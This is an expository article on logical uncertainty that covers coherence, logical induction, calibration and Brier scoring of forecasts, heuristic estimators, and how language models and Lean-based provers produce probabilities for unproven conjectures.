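# Language models and automated provers as sources of probabilities for unproven mathematical statements

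## What it means to give an unproven statement a probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a statement is true when logic and definitions already settle the answer but nobody has worked it out. Mathematicians express it when they call a conjecture likely. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, will state a probability that a mathematical claim is true if a user asks for one. Programs that search for proofs estimate how promising each approach is. Such a number is a credence if it represents a degree of belief in the statement, on a scale from 0 to 1, but many of the numbers that programs produce measure something else.

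The usual example is a distant digit of pi, such as the one in position 10^100, which Yuan (2016) uses in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Nobody has the computing power to find this digit, and most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. The digit has a fixed value, so the 1/10 describes a reasoner who has done none of the relevant computation. It does not rest on a proven frequency, because mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi in the long run.

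In Yuan's other example, the prime number theorem implies that a large untested number N has roughly a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. If the reasoner then looks at the last digit and sees that the number is odd, the chance doubles to about 1 in 115. The probability changed because the reasoner did a little work on the same number.

### Why probability theory leaves no room for doubt about theorems

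Axioms are the statements that a branch of mathematics starts from, such as Peano's axioms for whole-number arithmetic. A proof is a finite chain of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of inference. The last statement in the chain is a theorem. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true without a proof. Resolving a conjecture means proving or disproving it.

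Suppose a reasoner is certain of the axioms and gives every other statement a probability. Yuan calls the assignment coherent if it meets three conditions, where ⊤ stands for a trivially true statement:

- P(⊤) = 1
- P(φ) = P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are equivalent
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ)

Given the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to ⊤, so every theorem gets probability 1, and every statement that the axioms refute gets probability 0. A long enough calculation would prove which value the digit in position 10^100 has, so the statement of that value is a theorem, and a coherent reasoner gives it probability 1 and the other nine values probability 0. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

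*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) derives the same result from the single rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since in logic any statement implies a true one. So the reasoner has to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

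Assigning probability 1/2 to an unknown claim, but otherwise reasoning as usual, leads to absurd results. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of a bet on whether a distant digit of pi is odd. One of the two answers is false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. Giving that answer probability 1/2 therefore makes the bet worth 500 million dollars.

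The statistician Cosma Shalizi looked for a solution in *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) but did not find one. Probability theory assigns probabilities to a collection of events, which one could limit to those a reasoner can easily deduce. A hard conjecture may then fall outside the collection and have no probability. If the conjecture is in fact a theorem, one can still bracket it between events in the collection, but Shalizi points out that each of those has probability 0 or 1, so the brackets are of little use.

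No computer program could meet the requirement. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some statements neither provable nor refutable, and no program can settle all of those statements consistently. *Embedded Agency* (2019) extends this to probabilities, stating that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with such a theory. If a program could compute a consistent assignment, it could go through all statements one by one and keep either the statement or its negation, choosing one that had positive probability together with everything it had already kept. This would settle every statement consistently, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

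A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute is independent of them. Peano's axioms, for example, cannot prove their own consistency, although nearly all mathematicians take it to be true. "Provable" always means provable from some stated set of axioms, and a statement can be true of the whole numbers without being provable from Peano's. As Shalizi explains, an independent statement holds in some of the structures that satisfy the axioms and fails in others, so a coherent reasoner can give it a probability strictly between 0 and 1. New theorems will not change that probability, because theorems already have probability 1 and learning something certain changes nothing. Ordinary probability theory therefore allows doubt about independent statements but not about provable statements whose proofs nobody has found, which is the opposite of what mathematicians working on a conjecture need.

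One response is to weaken coherence until a computer can satisfy it, as Garrabrant and colleagues do with logical induction. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that we should be modeling fractional credences in necessary truths at all. A chess player who walks into a mate in two already knew how every piece moves, and learns no new facts from the explanation afterwards. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz argues that the player had the information, but not in a form they could act on. On either view, a credence in an unproven statement depends on how much work the reasoner has done, so two reasoners who accept the same axioms can reasonably hold different credences.

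### Lean and automated provers

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language and leave routine steps to the reader. Lean, which dates from 2013, is a proof assistant, meaning a language for writing mathematics together with a program that checks every step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians formalize a proof by rewriting it as code that Lean can verify. Subramanian's lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), explain that the design relies on a small trusted core, the kernel, which checks proofs from any untrusted source. This makes Lean well suited to checking proofs written by language models, whose output nobody should take on trust.

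An automated prover is a program that searches for proofs by itself. In many current provers, a language model proposes steps and Lean accepts or rejects them. Lean's news page mentions Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, and AxiomProver, which solved 8 of 12 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Since a search can branch in thousands of directions, a prover needs a way to choose which unfinished proof to extend next. The number it assigns to an unfinished proof for this purpose is called a value estimate, and the model, or part of a model, that produces it is called the critic.

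Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it doesn't check that the statement matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. A mismatch is called misformalization. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to define a complicated-looking statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove something else.

A conjecture can be misstated before it is formalized in Lean. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a model open conjectures to resolve. Their wording of one allowed a parameter to equal zero, in which case the equation imposed no real condition. The model correctly answered the question as written, but its answer did not address the question they had meant to ask. Some of the other Lean proofs in the study assume geometric facts because Mathlib, Lean's shared library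 of mathematics, does not yet contain the theory behind them. Those proofs establish their results only if the assumed facts are true.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks how likely a conjecture is may want the probability that it is true, that it is provable from given axioms, or that a given system will resolve it within a given budget (a success forecast). If they have a written proof, they may want the probability that the proof is correct. During a search, a prover often needs the expected number of steps left to a proof, which is not a probability.

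The Riemann hypothesis shows how much these can differ. Posed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, it concerns where the zeta function equals zero and bears on how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude, the company's language model.

Mathematicians had high credence in the hypothesis long before it was proved. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, they had widely assumed for decades that it was true, and the proof's conclusion did not surprise them.

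The probability that the Riemann hypothesis is provable can differ from the probability that it is true. If the hypothesis were false, the zeta function would have a nontrivial zero off the critical line, and a finite calculation could confirm it. A false Riemann hypothesis could therefore be refuted, so if the hypothesis is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, it is true. Anyone who trusts those axioms must give truth at least as high a probability as provability, and the difference is the probability that the hypothesis is true but has no proof. The continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the same axioms, so its probability of being provable from them is zero, but mathematicians still disagree about whether it has a truth value at all.

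Forecasts that a proof would be found were far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, about the Millennium problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. The superforecasters gave a 10% probability that another of these would be solved by the end of 2026, so their probability for the Riemann hypothesis could not coherently have been higher. The mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Someone can consistently give a conjecture a 0.99 probability of being true and a 0.05 probability of being resolved this year. For example, most complexity theorists believe P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, but Lance Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine" (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, Computational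 Complexity, 2026).

A success forecast also means little unless the budget is stated. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. At 50 dollars an attempt, they resolved 147 (30%). On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with 200 dollars an attempt, the best single model resolved 44%. The two runs are not strictly comparable, but the extra money had no effect on whether the conjectures were true. A high success forecast also does not imply a high credence in the statement. A disproof counts as a resolution, so if a system is nearly certain to find a counterexample, its success forecast should be close to 1 even though the statement is almost certainly false.

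The probability that a written proof is correct differs from the probability that the statement is true, because a proof of a true statement can have gaps. James Maynard of Oxford put the probability that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct at 98 or 99% soon after it was announced, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof the next day, in a statement that appears in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). They had checked that the hypothesis was formalized correctly, that the code compiled and proved exactly that formal statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo. The hypothesis is now known to be true, but this gives a referee very little evidence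 about whether Masullo's draft has a gap.

Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Lines are only a rough measure of steps, and a much shorter proof may exist, but by that route millions of steps remained at the outset, even though hardly anyone doubted the statement. If a statement has even a small chance of having no proof, the expected number of steps left is infinite, so any finite estimate has to assume that a proof exists or cap the count.

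### Scoring the numbers against outcomes

A success forecast can be scored once the system has used up its budget, but a credence in a statement's truth can be scored only after a person or machine settles the statement. Scores for such credences therefore cover only settled conjectures, which may well differ from the ones still open.

Write pᵢ for the forecast on item i and yᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster has good calibration if, of the statements given 70%, about 70% turn out true, and likewise at every other level. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the things to ask of any good reasoner about logical facts. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from it. One sorts the N forecasts into bands, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each band, and averages the gaps, with each band weighted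 by the number n of forecasts it holds:

ECE = sum over bands of (n/N) × |average forecast − observed frequency|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters can expect to do best by stating their real credence. A forecaster whose credence is q and who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q.

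AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking ability and ignores the size of the numbers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one success and one failure)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Three invented forecasters each gave probabilities for the same six unresolved conjectures, two of which later turned out to be true.

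| Conjecture | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1/3 |
| D | 0 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1/3 |
| E | 0 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 1/3 |
| F | 0 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 1/3 |
| **ECE** | | 0.467 | 0.020 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.385 | 0.114 | 0.222 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

With bands 0.2 wide, Ana's forecasts for A, B and C fall between 0.8 and 1. They average 0.90, but only two of the three conjectures are true, a gap of 0.233. Her other three forecasts average 0.70, and none of those conjectures is true, a gap of 0.70. Each band holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.233 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.467. The squared errors are 0.0025, 0.81, 0.0225, 0.5625, 0.49 and 0.4225, which add up to 2.31 and have a mean of 0.385. Ana did worse than someone who answered 0.5 every time, who would have scored 0.25.

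Ana still ranks the conjectures well. Two true conjectures and four false ones make eight true-false pairs, and she has only one in the wrong order, since she put B above C. Her AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. Ben ranks the conjectures exactly as Ana does and so has the same AUROC, but his probabilities are close to the observed frequencies. Carla knows only the base rate, the share of comparable conjectures that turn out true, and assigns it to all six. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts are useless for choosing among the six. Her Brier score is still better than Ana's, because that score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart.

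Six forecasts are far too few for a serious estimate of ECE, which also depends on the choice of bands. Real studies have the same problem in their extreme bands. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the top band, from 0.9 up, contained a single conjecture. Their overall result looks much like Ana's. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave success forecasts averaging 0.617 for 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and resolved 9 of them, about 10%. The Brier score was 0.351 and the ECE 0.513, yet the AUROC was 0.714. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first, but would have greatly overestimated how many the model would resolve.

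## How an ideal reasoner would assign such probabilities

We can ask whether a credence in an open conjecture came from sound reasoning, even though we cannot score the credence until the conjecture is settled. To answer, we need an account of how to reason soundly without being able to work out every consequence of the axioms. The most developed account is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out in *Logical Induction* (2016).

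Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability with an argument about betting that treats a credence as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a statement should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true, and to sell such a ticket for the same amount. If their credences break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can combine such bets into a Dutch book, a package that loses them money however things turn out.

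The Dutch book argument sets too strict a standard for mathematics. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know can construct a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Logical induction still uses bets, but it relaxes the standard by considering only betting strategies that a program can compute quickly and by allowing the reasoner to lose a limited amount of money.

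### Theorems, prices and traders

The construction runs in steps called days. Each day, a theorem-proving program called a deductive process adds sentences to a list. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture the process as a community of mathematicians submitting computer-checked proofs to a shared database.

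On each day n, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone can buy or sell shares at the posted price.

Traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. A trader must produce its orders for day n in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. The orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but they must do so continuously, so that a tiny change in a price changes the orders only slightly.

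In an example from the paper, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one of Goldbach's conjecture, at a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has listed "1 + 1 = 2", these holdings are worth $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader has gained at least 53 cents without any information about the conjecture. Before the listing, the trader could in principle have lost $6.47, because nothing on the list ruled out "1 + 1 ≠ 2".

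### What counts as exploiting the prices

To define exploitation, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with the list on that day and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so it may contradict the axioms in ways that nobody has discovered yet. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the value of the total holdings, cash included, in world W, the relevant set of values is

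{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, because its possible gains are then unlimited while it risks only a limited loss.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10, the lowest value the trader's holdings reach is −$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 onwards, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is $500 ahead after 1,000 days. This trader exploits the market because its gain keeps growing while its possible losses stay limited. A trader that bought 10 shares, sold them at a profit, then bought 100, then 1,000 and so on might also keep getting richer, but it would not count as exploiting the market because its possible losses would grow without limit.

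A trader can exploit prices even on sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list of proved sentences, these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

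### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes one. It works in four steps:

1. The algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and if the program fails to produce a valid order in time, it counts as placing no order that day.
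2. For trader number k and every whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars. It shrinks the copy's orders whenever they could lose more than the copy has left in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.
3. It pools the copies, giving each a weight of 2^−(k+b), and brings in one new trader a day. The budgets multiplied by their weights add up to 2, so the pool can never lose more than $2. If any single trader exploited the market, the pool would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains and would exploit the market too.
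4. It searches for prices at which the pool's orders for day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days this comes to less than a dollar, so the pool does not exploit the market, and therefore no polynomial-time trader does.

Suitable prices always exist because the pool's orders vary continuously with the prices. Any list of prices can be adjusted by raising each price by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowering it by the number the pool would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this adjustment leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot gain.

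In an invented example, two traders bet on one sentence. At price p, the first orders 0.6 − p shares, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The second orders 0.9 − p shares. With weights of 1/4 and 1/8, the pool orders (0.6 − p)/4 + (0.9 − p)/8 shares, which is zero at p = 0.70. This price is a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.9, and it is closer to 0.6 because the first trader has more money behind it. If a trader keeps losing, it uses up its budget, its orders shrink, and the price moves towards what the other traders would pay.

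A trader can profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. For example, if φ and "not φ" together cost less than a dollar, a very simple program can make money by buying both. The final prices therefore combine many small pieces of knowledge, mostly about how sentences relate to one another.

Without continuity, the method would fail on sentences about the prices themselves, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would trade at every possible price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents.

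### What the criterion guarantees

The results below assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually lists their consequences.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents a swing without ever holding more than one share. The limits are also coherent in the sense of the previous section, so theorems have limit 1 and sentences that the axioms refute have limit 0.

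Convergence and coherence in the limit do not constrain the prices on any particular day. A program could get theorems right in the end by pricing every sentence at 0 and switching its price to 1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors do better because their prices can become accurate before the proofs arrive. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are.

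For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves the case for n, but the run may not finish until day 2ⁿ. For large enough n, the reasoner nonetheless assigns a probability close to 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

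Prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences. Suppose a program can list, in polynomial time, triples of sentences for which the axioms prove that exactly one sentence is true. The sum of the nth triple's prices on day n then approaches 1 as n grows. This holds for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" even while nobody can tell which is correct.

Calibration also requires that a program can list the sentences in polynomial time, that the axioms prove or disprove each one, and that the price falls within a given range, say 0.7 to 0.8, infinitely often. If the share of true sentences among those priced in that range approaches a limit, the limit lies within the range. Otherwise, the share keeps returning close to the range.

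The share of true sentences among those given the same credence can fail to settle when outcomes come in blocks. Suppose a list has blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences and so on, and the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of pi that nobody can predict. A credence of 0.5 is right for each sentence, but after a large true block, almost all the sentences so far are true and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. Real conjectures can mislead in the same way if they are linked so that either all are true or all are false.

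Calibration is also easy to fake, since a reasoner can say 0.8 about some statements it is sure of to make up for others it overrated. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about bias. Let yᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it, and let weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, pick out some of the cases. The bias on those cases is

bias = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

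The weights may follow any rule that a program can compute in polynomial time and that depends continuously on the prices. The bias then keeps returning close to 0. It converges to 0 if a program can compute the outcome of each chosen case before the market prices the next one.

A logical inductor also avoids permanent certainty about sentences independent of the axioms. The price of φ has a limit above 0 if the axioms do not refute φ, and below 1 if they do not prove it. Consider a trader with one dollar that buys a share of φ when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. The trader never spends more than its dollar, but if the price went to 0 it would collect infinitely many shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world. The guarantee applies only to the limit, so on a particular day the price of an unsettled sentence can be exactly 0 or 1.

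Another result is that the price of φₙ on day n approaches the market's expectation of its price on a later day. If a reasoner expects its confidence in a statement to rise, it should therefore raise that confidence now.

### Analogies and special cases

Mathematicians often believe a conjecture because it resembles something they have already proved. In the discussion below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield doubted that logical induction explains such judgments, which he considers central to mathematical thought. Benson-Tilsen replied that the prices do reflect some analogies. If a program can write down two sequences of sentences that are usually both true or both false, prices for one sequence will follow prices for the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman was not sure that many real analogies take this form. Benson-Tilsen also argued more broadly that if mathematicians have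 a repeatable way of making good guesses, a polynomial-time trader could presumably use it too. The prices would then be at least as accurate as the guesses in the long run, but this doesn't explain how mathematicians make those guesses.

Corfield's own example is easier to connect to the theory. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. Suppose the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes this test is 0.1. The probability of passing was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the new credence is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The person already knew the area of a ring and has learned only that the formula agrees with it. Logical inductors allow this kind of update. Dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, for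 each sentence φ, gives a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added.

### Digits that look random

Let the nth sentence, φₙ, state that the digit of pi at a position given by the Ackermann function is a 7. These sentences are easy to write down, but the function grows so fast that nobody could compute more than the first few of the digits. Assume that the digits are pseudorandom: no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subset of these positions in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.1 as n grows.

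A trader could again profit if the price stayed well above or below 10 cents. At 15 cents, it could sell one share of each of 1,000 sentences for $150 and eventually pay out about $100. At 6 cents, it could buy one share of each for $60 and eventually collect about $100. Neither strategy is profitable when the price is near 10 cents. The trader has to keep few bets open at a time, because it may wait very long for each digit and its possible losses must stay limited.

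The credence of 0.1 is temporary. Once the deductive process computes a digit, the credence that it is a 7 moves toward 0 or 1. The credence would also change if someone found a partial pattern. Suppose a fast test revealed only which of these digits are odd, and the five odd digits were equally common. The credence in a 7 would go to 1/5 where the digit is odd and to 0 where it is even. The right credence therefore depends on which patterns a fast program can find, and the assumption that there are none in these digits is unproven.

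### Where the guarantees run out

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. To set one day's prices, it tries lists of prices one after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the pool's orders. A hundred sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations. A user also cannot direct the algorithm's computation to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

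A deeper problem is that nobody can calculate how long the guarantees take to apply, even with faster computers. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence φ and any margin ε, a deadline after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin ε where the price is at or below 1 − ε after the deadline. If φ is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price has a limit below 1, so the search finds such a margin. No program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can compute the deadlines.

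The criterion also does not restrict any finite stretch of prices. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price on day 23 were changed to zero. So no finite record of a mathematician's or a program's credences can violate the criterion.

Another limit is that some questions may stay open however long a reasoner computes. Given enough time, a known procedure would determine whether a given 500-digit number is the product of exactly two primes. No known procedure is certain to settle the Collatz conjecture, and the axioms may not settle it at all. The conjecture states that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually gives 1. One can call doubt about the 500-digit number "logical uncertainty" and doubt about the Collatz conjecture "mathematical uncertainty", although Garrabrant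 and colleagues use "logical uncertainty" for both.

Logical induction is much more informative about the 500-digit number than about the Collatz conjecture. The theorems on calibration, bias and pseudorandom digits apply only to sentences that the axioms prove or disprove. For an independent sentence, the criterion requires little more than that the probability converge to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 that is consistent with the limits for related sentences. It doesn't determine whether that limit is near 0.01 or near 0.99.

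Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that credence in "every number has this property" should approach 1 as a reasoner sees more cases confirmed. A logical inductor does not always meet this condition. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but not provable from Peano's axioms, a logical inductor will eventually assign each case a probability near 1, but its probability for the general statement will converge to something below 1. This is because the conjecture would fail in some structures that satisfy Peano's axioms but contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. No computable method can both satisfy Gaifman's condition and become coherent in the limit.

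One response is to open trading in a sentence only after the deductive process has shown that the axioms settle it. The argument against computable deadlines would then no longer apply, so a version with useful guarantees might be possible, although this change alone does not provide one. Many practical questions could still be traded. For example, one could in principle check whether any program below a certain size can break a given cipher within a fixed number of steps. But the Collatz and twin prime conjectures would have no price, because neither has been shown to be settled by the axioms.

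### Other proposals

Gaifman returned to the subject in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), where he requires probabilities to be coherent only within a limited collection of sentences, under the deductions available inside it. A theorem whose proof passes through sentences outside the collection can then have a probability below 1.

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a random process for building a theory. The process draws sentences one at a time, favoring short ones, and keeps each one that doesn't contradict those already kept. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the resulting theory. A program can approximate these probabilities, and they are coherent in the limit. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the main advantage of logical induction over Demski's method is that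 its probabilities become reasonable before the deductive process proves or disproves the statements.

Marcus Hutter and colleagues, in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2013), prioritized Gaifman's condition on examples. Their probabilities are coherent, satisfy that condition, and rule out no consistent statement in advance. But no program can even approximate them, as Will Sawin and Demski proved the same year. Garrabrant's group made the opposite choice, favoring computability over learning general laws from examples.

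Vadim Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) replaces the endless sequence of days with questions drawn at random from a known source, such as random numbers of a given length. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time method has a noticeably lower expected squared error, which for yes-or-no questions is the expected Brier score. No quick test can therefore reveal a bias in an optimal estimator. If an estimator were 0.1 too high on a recognizable quarter of the questions, subtracting 0.1 there would lower its mean squared error by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. The definition is hard to apply to famous open problems because they are not drawn at random from a known source.

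All of these proposals set conditions on how credences should fit together or match outcomes, but they do not explain how a mathematician can get a probability from an argument that falls short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) addresses that problem. It starts from a rule Tao stated in 2012: if one knows the probabilities of two events and nothing about how they are related, one should provisionally multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur.

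The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives each pair about a 1/(ln N)² chance of both being prime, so we expect about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. The expected number grows without limit as N increases, so if we also treat different pairs as independent, the probability of infinitely many twin primes is 1.

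The same steps would show that infinitely many primes differ by 1, which is false because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. The probability of 1 covers only chance variation, not the possibility that someone will notice a connection between the two events. For twin primes, the known connections raise the estimate by about 30%. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, while divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes reduces that chance somewhat.

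The method also gives less extreme answers. SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns data into a string of 256 bits. If each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs independently has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), by Neyman, lists earlier arguments of this type, including one that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave for Fermat's last theorem in 1971. They replaced the perfect powers with random sets of similar density and showed that the corresponding statement would almost surely hold. The theorem turned out to be true. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too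 seriously, because without a formal standard one can't tell how often equally convincing arguments support false statements.

The formal standard they are looking for is a heuristic estimator. Unlike Lean, which only accepts or rejects, it would take a statement together with any set of arguments and return a probability, which later arguments could change. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

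- A known constant has itself as its estimate.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- The estimator accepts proofs: given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, it never again returns a negative estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- Without any reason to think two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

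*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) reports that no estimator was known to meet all six requirements. Estimates can go wrong even for a small circuit, such as one with three input bits that outputs 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, a probability of 0.25. Treating every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 0.47, which is wrong because two of the gates share an input. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

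A valid argument would sometimes make even an ideal estimator's estimate less accurate. Suppose we know only that A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead an estimator on purpose.

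Logical induction and heuristic estimation are methods for different questions. A logical inductor shown the argument above would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture until similar arguments had predicted many other results correctly. Christiano and colleagues think people are in much the same position, relying on a form of reasoning that has often worked but that nobody has yet made precise.

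### Standards for any source of credences

Since no finite record can violate the logical induction criterion, anyone who wants to test actual credences needs finite versions of these requirements. Whether trained systems meet them is an empirical question. The proposals suggest six:

- Credences in related statements fit together. A statement and its negation add up to 1, equivalent wordings get the same number, and no statement gets a higher number than something it plainly implies.
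- Credences match frequencies, both overall and within any group of statements that a quick test can pick out.
- If earlier cases follow a pattern, credences in later cases follow it before the proofs arrive. If no quick method predicts the cases, each credence equals the base rate.
- Only a proof or a disproof justifies a credence of 1 or 0.
- Extra computation makes credences more accurate on average, and nobody can predict beforehand whether it will raise or lower them.
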